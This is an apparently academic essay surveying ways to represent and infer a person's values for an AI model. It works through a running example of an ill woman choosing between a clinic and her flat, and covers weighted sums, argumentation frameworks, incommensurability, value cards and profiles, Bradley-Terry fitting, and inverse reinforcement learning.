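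The drawback is that the smallest advantage on the first value outweighs any loss on the others. The philosopher James Griffin calls this relation trumping, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains. Exact ties are rare when scores are finely measured, so in practice the assistant would use only the first value. Griffin also describes a milder relation that seems more realistic for Ines, in which any gain in independence outranks any further gain in safety once she has enough safety.

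Treating small differences as ties, an obvious fix, can make the ranking circular. Suppose the assistant ignores differences in efficiency below 0.5, and there is a third, slower route with scores of −2.4 and −0.4. The highway now beats the city centre because they tie on efficiency and the highway uses less fuel. The slow route beats the highway for the same reason. But the city centre beats the slow route because the efficiency gap between them is 0.6, so whichever route the assistant chooses, another beats it.

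A partial order leaves some pairs unranked. Morgan and Wyner found both partial and total orders of values in the systems they reviewed, and occasionally numerical weights. The most cautious partial order over options ranks one option above another only if the first is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. This leaves the two original routes unranked, because each is better than the other on one value.

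The assistant can say more if it knows roughly how someone weighs the values. If the driver's ratio of weights is between 1 and 2, the highway is better throughout that range, so the assistant can recommend it without knowing the exact ratio. If the ratio is between 2 and 4, the highway is better at one end and the city centre at the other, so the assistant can't recommend either. This seems an honest way to use rough information, although it sometimes leaves the assistant without an answer.

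### Comparing arguments instead of scores

The methods so far compare options, but people who disagree often exchange arguments. In *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon describes two people debating a rise in income tax. One supports it because it promotes equality, and the other opposes it because enterprise deserves a reward. Because they rank equality and enterprise differently, each may accept that the other has a point and still not change position.

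His model consists of a set of arguments, a list of which arguments attack which, a value for each argument and an audience's ranking of the values. An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. It succeeds if the two arguments have the same value or if the audience has not ranked their values. The audience can be a single person. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) defines an audience as a partial order on the values, with a complete ranking as a special case.

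Bench-Capon applies the model to a problem from legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. He enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out, and uses some of hers. The dispute has six arguments:

| Argument | Value | Attacked by |
|---|---|---|
| A. Hal may use someone else's property to save his life | Life | B, E |
| B. Hal must compensate Carla | Property | C |
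| C. Nobody should die because they are too poor to pay | Life | D, F |
| D. Even starvation does not excuse theft | Property | A |
| E. Hal is endangering Carla's life | Life | B |
| F. Nobody may save their own life by endangering another's | Life | A |

If the audience ranks life above property, B's attack on E fails, so E stands and defeats A, which allows D and F to stand. F then defeats C, the only argument against B, so B stands too. If the audience ranks property above life, C's attack on B fails. B then defeats A and E, so D and F stand again. Hal therefore owes Carla compensation under either ranking. Bench-Capon calls such conclusions objectively acceptable. They would be useful to an assistant because it could act on them without knowing how the person ranks the values.

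But the result depends on which arguments are on the list. If Carla is a pharmacist who doesn't need insulin herself, E no longer applies. An audience that puts life first then accepts only A and C, so Hal owes nothing, while an audience that puts property first still requires him to pay. Bench-Capon also gives rules for adding an argument where it will change the status of another. These rules are useful in a debate, but they also let whoever supplies the arguments influence the outcome. If Ines's assistant both collected and evaluated the arguments, an omission could matter as much as a wrong ranking.

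The model also leaves out amounts. If "this route is quicker" and "this route uses less fuel" attack each other, the argument with the higher-ranked value stands, whether the difference in fuel is a litre or a tankful. For a simple choice like this, the model gives the same answer as strict priority.

It is easy to compute which arguments are acceptable under one known ranking of values, but Morgan and Wyner note that it can be very hard to find out whether any ranking would make a given argument acceptable. This second problem is NP-hard even in quite restricted cases, so no known method stays fast as the number of arguments grows. This limits the model more for software that has to persuade many audiences than for an assistant that already has its one user's ranking.

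### Options that may have no ranking

A value system function gives every option a number, so for any two options, either one scores higher or they score the same. The philosopher Joseph Raz denies that options always compare like this. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either.

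Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls the reasoning behind this the small-improvement argument. Applied to the clinic and the flat, judged as places for Ines to recover, it has four steps:

1. The clinic is neither better nor worse than the flat.
2. The clinic with slightly better food would be better than the clinic as it is.
3. The clinic with slightly better food would still not be better than the flat.
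4. If the clinic and the flat were equally good, anything better than the clinic would also be better than the flat. Steps 2 and 3 show that this is false, so they are not equally good.

If the first three steps are right, no number can place the clinic correctly relative to the flat, however the weights are chosen. Rabinowicz (2009) points out in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* that this rules out even numbers that only show the order of the options.

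One objection is that one of the options is in fact better and Ines can't tell which. Chang takes this seriously, since very different things are hard to compare, but she thinks it fails in some cases. Someone who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea may judge that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would not taste better than the coffee. She knows everything relevant and is the authority on what tastes better to her.

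A sceptic could accept this for drinks but not for careers, so Chang adds an argument that doesn't rely on anyone's judgment of a particular pair. With a high enough salary, a legal career is better than a philosophical one, and with a low enough salary it is worse. Suppose that one extra dollar can never turn the worse career into the better one. Then at some salary in between, the legal career is neither better nor worse. If the two careers were equally good at that salary, fifty cents less would make law worse and fifty cents more would make it better. One dollar would then turn the worse career into the better one, which contradicts the assumption, so the careers can't be equally good.

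This resembles the puzzle about baldness, in which losing one hair never seems to make a man bald. John Broome and others therefore think that "better" is vague. On their view, at some salaries it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, claims that this argument can't distinguish such vagueness from a real failure of comparison. Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability, but he relies on a principle to which other philosophers have found many counterexamples.

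Chang replies that stipulating an answer does not settle how two options compare. If people agree to call a man with a thousand hairs bald, there is nothing more to find out about whether he is bald. But if Ines's son declared that the clinic counts as better, she would still wonder whether it was. This difference is real, but perhaps it shows only that more depends on what we call "better" than on what we call "bald".

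Another response is to accept that the person's order is incomplete. The driver whose ratio of weights lies between 2 and 4 already has such an order. A city route that was 0.01 better on efficiency would still lose at a ratio of 2 and win at a ratio of 4, so the small improvement leaves the routes unranked. Ordinary weights can therefore reproduce the pattern in the argument if the assistant doesn't require one exact weight.

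Chang thinks an incomplete order leaves something out, because options it doesn't rank can still be comparable. She asks readers to compare Mozart's creativity with Michelangelo's, and to imagine a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, who are each slightly less creative in one respect than the one before. The last sculptor is so bad that Mozart is clearly more creative. If a small difference in one respect can't make two comparable things incomparable, Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Since neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative and they are not equally creative, Chang concludes that there is a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par. Her argument also relies on small steps, so the vagueness objection can be raised against it.

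Parity would be awkward to program because, as Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) note, it is not transitive, unlike equality. The clinic may be on a par with the flat, and the flat on a par with the same clinic serving better food, even though the better food makes the clinic a better option. Giving each option a range of numbers instead of a single number would not solve the problem either, since Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that such ranges are incompatible with parity.

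Another of Raz's arguments is a problem for anyone who wants to ask about exchange rates. Most people would be indignant if offered money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what makes someone capable of companionship. He doesn't mean that companionship has strict priority, because then anyone who chose the money would be acting against reason. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on social conventions. Even so, if Ines refused to say what sum would make up for a month without her son, the assistant should not treat her answer as missing data and estimate a figure.

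### What to do when no option wins

The accounts differ in what they tell a system to do. The table follows the Stanford Encyclopedia's discussion, applied to an assistant:

| If the options are… | The assistant should… |
|---|---|
| Ranked, but nobody knows how | Look for more information, and treat any choice as a guess |
| Vaguely ranked | Accept that it may be indeterminate which choice is justified |
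| Incomparable | Choose either, if a choice only has to be no worse than the alternatives; if it has to be at least as good as them, no choice is justified |
| On a par | Treat either choice as justified |

An assistant can check for a near tie by asking Ines whether slightly better food would settle the matter in favour of the clinic. If it would, the options were nearly equal, and more precise weights might help. If it would not, more precise weights won't help. Her answer does not distinguish vagueness from parity, but in both cases the assistant should stop presenting a tiny difference between two totals as a recommendation.

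Allowing software to choose either option is risky when it makes many decisions in a row. Suppose Ines lives in her flat with grocery deliveries, and the assistant moves her to a clinic that is neither better nor worse. Later it moves her back to the flat without deliveries, because that is neither better nor worse than the clinic. Each move was permissible, but she is now worse off than when she started. Broome answers that choosing the clinic over the flat also means rejecting any worse version of the flat. A program can follow this rule by recording the options it has given up and refusing any new option that is worse than one of them. Broome allows people to change their minds, provided they disown the earlier choice, but only Ines can do that for her own decisions.

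Chang thinks that people settle such cases by committing to one option, which gives them new reasons to stay with it. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that fully autonomous robots can't do this. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang says that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts a person's values. She wants AI systems to recognise hard choices and hand them back to people, although she expects this to be expensive.

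In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that agents built to optimise several objectives at once cannot recognise incommensurable options, so they would not know when to ask a person. He adds that keeping a person involved is inadequate in many settings where agents make decisions.

Ines illustrates the second difficulty, because she is too ill to answer. The assistant can still rule out any option that is worse than another on every value she holds. Among the rest, it can favour one she could easily reverse, such as a clinic booked by the week while her flat is kept ready, and ask her as soon as she is well enough to decide.

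## Values written as text and read by a language model

A formal model needs a grounding for every value in every context where the assistant might act, and nobody wrote one for Ines's rehabilitation. The alternative is to give a description of what she cares about, in ordinary words, to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text. The model already contains much information about clinics, sons and handrails, so it can rank her options without a formula for any of these.

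### Value cards

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, complain that most statements people call values are too vague to guide anything. In an earlier public consultation about chatbots, for example, participants agreed that "The AI should be fun". They propose three tests for a usable value:

1. People can understand it.
2. It is clear enough that someone can judge a language model's behaviour by it.
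3. There is some way to reconcile it with other values.

One approach adopts the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with a close friend may want it to be open and to suit an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion is a value, because it reflects something she cares about beyond the practical needs of the evening.

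*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* defines an attentional policy as anything a person attends to when making a choice. The policy is constitutive if she considers attending to that thing part of living well. A value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice, and a value card lists these policies under a title and a short summary.

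This format separates different meanings of the same word. "Honesty" becomes at least three cards, each describing something different the person attends to: the limits of her evidence, how the listener might misunderstand her, or whether her words feel true to herself. A card for Ines might list "help that I can pay for or return" and "tasks I can finish without asking my son". An assistant with that card would have no reason to count grocery deliveries as a loss of independence.

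### From a slogan to a card

Few people describe their values this way unprompted, so Klingefjord and colleagues used GPT-4 to interview 500 Americans about how ChatGPT should answer a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. If a participant replied with a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 could ask what good thing the rule protects, when the participant had lived by it, or what someone they admire would attend to. It then drafted a card and asked the participant for corrections.

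One participant began by writing that the girl should not have an abortion, because life is sacred to God and abortion is murder. When the chatbot asked for a personal experience, she quoted a commandment. When it asked again, she said that in college she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, because she was mostly concerned about herself. She said her faith had since matured, and she now thought about how others would feel and looked to the Bible for guidance. The chatbot turned this into a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs.

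The interview revealed far more than the slogan did, but the card omits a condition that seems important. The participant approved the card only for fellow Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was only about her, she repeated her condition, and the interview ended. A model that followed the printed card would help a Muslim user keep to Islam, even though she had explicitly rejected that use. The card also leaves out the feelings of others.

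About 97 percent of participants ended up with a card, and 89 percent felt the process represented them well. Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether cards generalise by asking participants which cards would be wise to apply to the question they had chosen. Participants picked cards written for that question 38.2 percent of the time and cards written for other questions 38.3 percent of the time. These similar rates are weaker evidence of generalisation than they appear, because a program had already selected the cards for their similarity to the participant's own value. The test also measures whether people approve of a card in a new situation, not whether the card predicts what its author would do there.

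### Value profiles

Ines is too ill for an interview. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, have a language model write the description from a person's past ratings instead. Their system has two parts:

- The **encoder** reads some of the person's ratings and writes a value profile that would explain them. They tried three general-purpose models from 2024, of which the largest, Gemini 1.5 Pro, worked best.
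- The **decoder**, a smaller model, reads the profile and a new item, and gives a probability for each answer the person might choose. They trained it on half of the raters and tested it on the other half.

They left the encoder untrained, partly to keep the profiles readable. They used six datasets:

| Dataset | What the ratings are about | Raters | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Opinions in the US | 10,000 | 731,000 |
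| ValuePrism | Moral judgments | 4,500 | 199,000 |
| DICES | Toxicity | 160 | 65,000 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Hate speech | 864 | 37,000 |
| Prism | Chatbot replies | 1,400 | 8,000 |
| Habermas-Likert | Opinions in the UK | 259 | 3,100 |

The researchers treated values, rights and duties as the raters in ValuePrism, rather than people, so only three of the four large datasets contain information about individuals.

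To measure how much a description helps, they calculate the decoder's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. The information in a description is the amount by which it reduces the average loss:

information = loss without the description − loss with it

Suppose the decoder's loss is 1.00 when it is given no information about a person, 0.80 when given her past ratings, and 0.86 when given a profile written from those ratings. The ratings reduce the loss by 0.20 and the profile reduces it by 0.14, so the profile keeps 70 percent of the usable information in the ratings. The real profiles kept more than 70 percent on all four large datasets. This percentage compares the profile with the ratings and doesn't measure the accuracy of the predictions. Where the ratings help little, a profile can keep most of their usable information and still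 improve the predictions only slightly.

Past ratings generally predicted best, followed by profiles and then demographic descriptions. The exception was OpinionQA, where demographic descriptions predicted better than profiles because political affiliation strongly predicts political opinions.

Sorensen and colleagues also tried replacing each person's profile with one of a few shared profiles. On OpinionQA and DICES, eight shared profiles predicted about as well as a separate profile for each person, which suggests that the individual profiles there mostly give the decoder information about what type of rater someone is. On the other two large datasets, shared profiles kept much less of the information.

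The more serious limit for Ines's assistant is that the old and new ratings always came from the same dataset. Predicting someone's next hate-speech rating from her earlier ones is like predicting Ines's forty-first train journey from her first forty. Sorensen and colleagues also acknowledge that several values may explain the same ratings and that the encoder may pick one arbitrarily. The encoder would have the same problem with Ines's bookings, and the finished profile would not show that its explanation was a guess.

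### Text, demographics and learned numbers

Later studies also find that demographics add little once a system has a good description of someone's values. *ExpertIVS* (2026) turns people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, into written narratives. A model then answers the same questionnaire on each person's behalf. Removing demographics from its input reduced accuracy only from 90.78 to 90.54 percent. But the narratives summarise the answers that the model has to reproduce, so the result shows how well they store those answers and is little evidence of how well the model would predict answers to new questions.

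Text competes less well with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program learns from behaviour and that people can't read. In *Textual User Taste* (2026), a study of music recommendation, embeddings predicted future listening better than written profiles did, and the combination did best. The profiles did contain information specific to the user, since a language model scored 0.656 without a profile, 0.776 with the user's own and 0.477 with somebody else's, on a ranking score with a maximum of 1. Taste in music is not a value in the sense used here, so this is evidence about the format only. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (2026) trains a model to write profiles that are meant to be both readable and useful as embeddings.

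Numerical profiles can also be readable. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), a profile consists of 19 scores from Schwartz's 57-item portrait questionnaire, each relative to the person's own average. The scores come from the person's answers about herself, so no encoder is needed to infer her values from her behaviour.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) finds that simply adding a user's raw history made reward models, which score a chatbot's possible replies, less accurate. Sorensen and colleagues found the opposite, probably because they had trained their decoder to use past ratings. How much a user's history helps depends on the model as well as on what the history contains.

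### Text and formal models compared

| | Text read by a language model | Formal model |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | The person can read all of it, but can't see how the model will interpret it | The person can read the names of the values, but often not the formulas |
| Correction | She can rewrite a sentence, but the effect is hard to foresee | She may need an engineer, who can calculate the effect |
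| Unforeseen cases | The model can nearly always give an answer | The program has no score if nobody has written a property |
| Auditability | A reviewer can see the text, but can't derive the decision from it | A reviewer can recalculate every score |

Sorensen and colleagues tested legibility by asking Gemini to match two profiles with two sets of predictions. For example, one profile might stress the collective good and the other individual liberty, with predictions about whether it is immoral to refuse a vaccine. Gemini matched them correctly in 80 to 96 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The differences between profiles therefore affect predictions in an understandable way. But the test used the pairs with the most different predictions, and a model did the matching, so it doesn't show that Ines could foresee the effect of a small edit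 to a profile.

*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) found that changing a user's written profile shifted a recommender model's internal representation of the user smoothly and in a consistent direction. But when the study grouped 1,500 users by these representations, the groups reflected the wording of the profiles and matched the users' favourite genres no better than chance. If wording also affects a model's decisions, Ines could change her assistant's behaviour by rephrasing a sentence whose meaning she wanted to keep.

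Text has its clearest advantage in unforeseen cases. Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy can't score fair reward until someone writes a property for it, whereas a language model can apply the phrase "fair reward" immediately, though it may apply it badly. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam from a chatbot instructed to "be helpful to users". The chatbot could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without the answers, and the instruction supports all three.

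Formal models are easier to audit than values written as text. The inverted fraction in the uHelp example was a bad mistake, but anyone could find it by trying a few numbers in the printed formula. If a language model misread "balanced give and take", there would be no formula to check. Edelman and colleagues note that when a model told to be helpful and safe recommends something harmful, it is hard to tell whether it misread "helpful", "safe" or the way they interact. Value cards help a little, because a system can record which card it used, though not how it interpreted the card.

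### Are preferences too thin?

Cards and profiles are meant to record what lies behind a person's choices. Many alignment methods record only the choices, usually by asking people which of two outputs they prefer. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers and found that most do not define values and rely heavily on preferences as a substitute. The review collected the papers through citations of four works on training models with human feedback, so the sample probably overstates the pattern, though those four works are central to the field.

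Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target. Their argument has three main steps:

1. A preference only orders two options and gives no reason for the order.
2. People construct their preferences from reasons. These reasons use "thick" concepts, such as health or helpfulness, which both describe a thing and evaluate it.
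3. To predict how someone's preferences extend to new options, in a way she would endorse, a system needs those reasons.

Replacing the ordering with a utility function, which gives each option a number, does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose someone buys ten apples and then two oranges. One function that fits these purchases gives apples a higher value than oranges. Another gives a value of 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases, which fits just as well but does not help predict what the person will buy on the next shopping trip.

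Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead model decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each concept separately, combines the evaluations where she can, and then decides. Some pairs of options may remain unranked. They propose that a general-purpose assistant aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, as agreed by the people it affects, rather than satisfy any one user's preferences.

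The best reply is to put the values inside the utility function. If the function weighs independence and safety as features of each option, it can rank options that nobody has compared before and show why the clinic came second. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make this reply themselves and see much in its favour. They also grant that utility functions are useful because they are compact, while a list of comparisons would be enormous and give little guidance in new cases.

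Their first objection is that a utility function assumes a person can always trade her values against each other. This seems right if the function gives each option a single number, but a defender can use ranges or partial orders instead. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which is also critical of aligning AI with preferences, points out that economists and decision theorists already have formal models of layered and changing preferences. Their second objection is that a simple feature can't capture a concept like helpfulness, which requires working out what the other person is trying to do. This shows that some features are hard to compute, but a feature can be any computation, including a language model's judgment. Wang adds that developers will probably keep using preferences because behavioural data are abundant, and that the standards of a role can also leave options incomparable.

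Edelman and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, reply that such repairs bring in ideas from outside the theory of preference. For instance, an economist who wants to exclude choices made under addiction must first decide which conditions disqualify a choice, and preferences alone can't settle that. I think the remaining disagreement is narrower than the slogans suggest.

A bare record of choices, such as Ines's train tickets, contains too little information to represent a person's values. A utility function built from well-grounded values contains enough, but most of that information comes from the groundings.

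### The model supplies the grounding

When a person's values are written as text, the language model has to interpret them. Suppose Ines's profile contains this sentence: "Ines values her independence and wants to rely on other people as little as possible." Two models read it and rank her options.

The first model applies the sentence to the coming weeks and ranks the flat with handrails and deliveries first, because nurses in the clinic would decide when she eats and washes. The second applies it to the years ahead and ranks the clinic first, because the clinic gives her the best chance of walking unaided again. The sentence reasonably supports both readings. A formal model could contain either one, but its designer would have had to specify the time period.

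The profile alone can't prevent models from disagreeing like this, and experiments are needed to measure how often real models do. Training can add to the problem. In Sorensen and colleagues' system, the decoder learns from thousands of other people's ratings what a phrase such as "high tolerance for offensive language" implies. Part of the phrase's meaning is therefore stored in the decoder, so a different decoder might draw different conclusions from the same profile.

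More detail in the profile helps, but the model has to interpret the added words too. Another approach is to store the person's verdicts on particular cases with the text. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, did this with 21 people's definitions of "respectful" behaviour, which varied widely. Participants watched a software agent pick apples on a grid divided into four orchards, each with its own owner, and explained whether it had acted respectfully. The system guessed what each person was basing the answers on, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and suggested other things to consider, such as whether it picked up garbage. It then asked about the cases it was least sure of. Across this study and a second one, with nine people and self-driving cars, the system captured people's definitions significantly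 more accurately than the baseline systems.

While Ines was well, her assistant could have asked whether she would accept a month of being looked after to walk unaided sooner. Her answer would have shown which of the two readings was right. The assistant could also save the question and use it to check that any new model still gives her answer before that model acts for her.

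## Inferring a person's values from choices and conduct

An assistant can't compute a weighted sum without importance weights, or build a value profile without information about the person. If Ines has supplied neither, her assistant has to infer her values from her choices. This is easiest with a series of choices between two options.

### Paired choices

Suppose that before her accident the assistant had shown Ines pairs of living arrangements and asked which she would prefer. It already has an alignment score for the independence and the safety of each arrangement, and it wants to find the weights. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each option a total, u, and makes the probability of choosing A over B depend only on the two totals:

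P(A over B) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B)))

The odds of choosing A are the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B. If each total is a weighted sum of alignment scores, the logarithm of these odds has a simple form:

log-odds of A = w_ind × (A's lead in independence) + w_safe × (A's lead in safety)

Two options with equal totals have log-odds of 0, which means a 50 percent chance of either. A small example can be fitted by hand. Ines answers two questions four times each, on different days:

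| Question | A's lead in independence | A's lead in safety | Times she picks A | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | −0.2 | 3 of 4 | ln(3/1) ≈ 1.10 |
| Second | 0.2 | −0.4 | 2 of 4 | ln(2/2) = 0 |

The second question gives 0.2 × w_ind − 0.4 × w_safe = 0, so independence has twice the weight of safety. Substituting this into the first question's equation gives 0.6 × w_safe = 1.10, so the weights are about 1.83 for safety and 3.66 for independence. The assistant can now predict Ines's answer to a new question. If A leads by 0.3 in independence and trails by 0.3 in safety, the log-odds are about 0.55, and Ines should pick A about 63 percent of the time.

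The ratio of the weights is the exchange rate between the two values, and the size of the weights shows how consistently she answers. If she had picked A nine times out of ten on the first question and still split evenly on the second, both weights would double and the ratio would stay at 2. The larger weights would mean that she wavers less, not that she cares more about anything. If she picked A every time, the log-odds would be infinite and no finite weights would fit, so in practice programs penalise very large weights.

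Eight answers are also far too few. If Ines had picked A three times instead of twice in the second question, the weights would have been 1.83 for independence and −1.83 for safety, and the assistant would have concluded that she wants to be less safe.

Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral reasoning into software, have written programs that learn from cases described by their ethical features. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who were publishing in the field by 2006, had a program learn *prima facie* duties, each of which holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. The program took examples of which action is preferable and derived general principles for choosing between actions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that these principles need not correspond to values that people actually hold, and that the method assumes everyone has the same preferences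 about actions. It could therefore learn a shared code of conduct, but not how Ines's preferences differ from her son's.

### From answers to conduct

Most of what an assistant observes is conduct, such as forty train bookings, rather than answers to questions. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for this kind of evidence. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a program learns to behave so as to collect the most reward. The inverse problem starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would produce it. One common version has four steps:

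1. Guess the weights in the reward function.
2. Work out how someone with that reward function would behave, if better actions were more likely but not certain.
3. Compare how often this imaginary person takes each action in each situation with how often the real person does.
4. Adjust the weights to narrow the gap, and repeat.

If the current weights imply that Ines would take the train on thirty of forty journeys, but she took it on all forty, the program raises the weight of whatever the train offers more of.

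Inferring a person's values from her conduct requires no effort from her, unlike asking her to compare pairs of options. But her conduct shows only which option she put first. If she always takes the train, any reward function that ranks the train above both a taxi and a lift from her son fits her choices perfectly, regardless of how it ranks the other two. If a strike stopped the trains, her assistant would need to know which of those two she prefers.

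### Learning the groundings, then the weights

A reward function found this way can also be hard to interpret, because it may output a single number with no indication of which values produced it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues keep the values separate by learning in two stages.

The first stage learns a grounding that everyone shares. Experts compare two courses of action on one value at a time and report which is better and by how much. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference in alignment scores into the number they report. A difference of 0.3 becomes 0.57, a difference of 0.8 becomes 0.69, and a tie becomes 0.5. The size of the difference matters because the second stage trades one value against another, and knowing only that A is more sustainable would not show how much efficiency that was worth. Few people could report such a number directly, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues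 suggest that people rate each course of action on an ordinary scale and that a program convert the ratings.

A neural network then learns a reward function for each value from these comparisons. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if the network fits the comparisons perfectly, and a chain of comparisons links all the examples, the learned scores differ from the true ones only by a constant, which cancels when the program compares two options. In the best case, where alignment depends linearly on p measured features, p + 1 well-chosen courses of action are enough.

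In the second stage, inverse reinforcement learning finds each person's weights from their own behaviour. The groundings stay fixed, so the program learns only one weight per value.

The method depends on three main assumptions:

- **Agreed groundings.** Everyone means roughly the same thing by each value in this context. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues think this is reasonable for some values in medicine, but acknowledge that it can fail in a multicultural society.
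- **Linear weights.** A person's value system is a weighted sum of alignment scores, and no weight is negative.
- **Rational choice.** People choose what serves their weighted values best, and other considerations only break ties.

They tested the method in two simulations. In the first, a firefighter in a burning high-rise acts on two values: professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible whatever the danger. The program learned the groundings from 10,000 comparisons. It then recovered the weights of six simulated firefighters, all to within 0.002 of the true weights. With these weights and the learned groundings, it ranked more than 99 percent of new pairs of action sequences correctly.

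In the second, simulated drivers crossed part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments, and cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. From 7,000 comparisons the program learned the groundings almost perfectly. For all ten drivers it found weights that reproduced their routes, apart from ties between equally good ones. But the weights themselves were sometimes wrong:

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | New pairs ranked correctly |
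|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.012, 0.011, 0.977 | 99.2% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

The driver in the second row does not care about fuel at all, yet the program gave sustainability a weight of 0.148. This happened because quick roads in this network also tend to save fuel, so a driver who wants to save time often takes the same route as one who wants to save fuel.

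The mistake hardly matters in the simulated Shanghai, but it would matter in a place where saving time and saving fuel conflict. Suppose one route is quicker than another by one unit, burns four more units of fuel and is equally comfortable. The real driver would take the quicker route, but it scores lower under the learned weights, because the extra fuel subtracts 4 × 0.148 = 0.59 and the time saved adds only 0.447.

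The accuracy figures also come from favourable conditions. The simulated people were built to satisfy the assumptions about weights and choice, so the results show that the algorithm works when those assumptions hold, but not whether they hold for real people. The program also used each simulated person's complete decision rule to calculate how often that person would take each action, whereas an assistant would have to estimate these frequencies from a limited record. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have tried a related method on real data about single decisions, but not yet on sequences of real behaviour.

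### Why different values fit the same behaviour

The Shanghai result is a mild case of underdetermination, where the evidence fits several answers equally well. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that inverse reinforcement learning has this problem in general, because many reward functions explain the same behaviour. The three explanations of Ines's train journeys are another case.

Inferring a person's values from their choices is even harder because choices also depend on beliefs. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it.

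The hardest version concerns how well people's choices serve their values at all. In the Bradley-Terry example, let β stand for how reliably Ines's choices follow her values, so that the log-odds become

log-odds of A = β × (w_ind × lead in independence + w_safe × lead in safety)

Ines's answers determine only the product of β and the weights. They fit β = 1 with weights of 3.66 and 1.83 and β = −1 with weights of −3.66 and −1.83 equally well. On the second reading, Ines dislikes both independence and safety and reliably picks what she wants less. Both readings make the same prediction for every future question, so more choices could not distinguish them.

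Nobody would believe the second reading, because we assume that people mostly pursue what they want. The assistant can't learn that assumption from the record of choices.

More ordinary biases raise the same difficulty and are harder to dismiss. Ines may book the train because the booking site shows it first and she has never looked further. Her forty bookings could therefore reflect either a value or a habit. If the assistant mistakes a habit for a value, it will go to some trouble to preserve it. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will override something she cares about, believing this is for her own good. To tell the two apart, the assistant needs either an assumption about which biases people have or evidence other than her bookings.

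### Assumptions about how values fit together

Such assumptions can come from prior knowledge about people. Bayesian theory of mind, which Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum developed as a model of how humans infer each other's mental states, starts with prior probabilities for a person's beliefs and desires and updates them after each action.

The same choice can support opposite conclusions about what a person wants, depending on the prior probability. Suppose Ben picks up a can of anchovies 95 percent of the time when he wants anchovies and 5 percent of the time, by mistake, when he wants tuna. If the prior probability that he wants anchovies is 10 percent, seeing him take the can raises that probability to about 68 percent. If he is known to hate anchovies and the prior is 1 percent, the probability rises only to about 16 percent, so he probably took the can by mistake.

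De Font-Reaulx wants to extend this reasoning from actions to values, because people care about many things that they never get a chance to show. He has never had a scorpion in his bedroom, but he values not having one. His proposal is that most values are instrumental: people hold them because they expect one thing to help bring about another. Someone who gets a flu vaccination probably values being vaccinated because she values not having flu. Leaving out some technical details, he calculates the value of an outcome o as

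V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is the value of the outcome o in itself. Each impact is how much o changes the expected value of some other outcome x, given the person's beliefs. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to her and avoiding it is worth 0. If she thinks a vaccination cuts her risk from 10 to 4 percent, the vaccination is worth 6. If she thinks she is already immune, it is worth nothing.

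An ordinary utility function would record that a person values both vaccination and staying well, but not that she values vaccination because it helps her stay well. A system therefore could not use the function to work out what she would think of a new treatment. If Ines's assistant had a record of such connections, it could infer that she would value a handrail she has never seen, because it would help her wash without her son.

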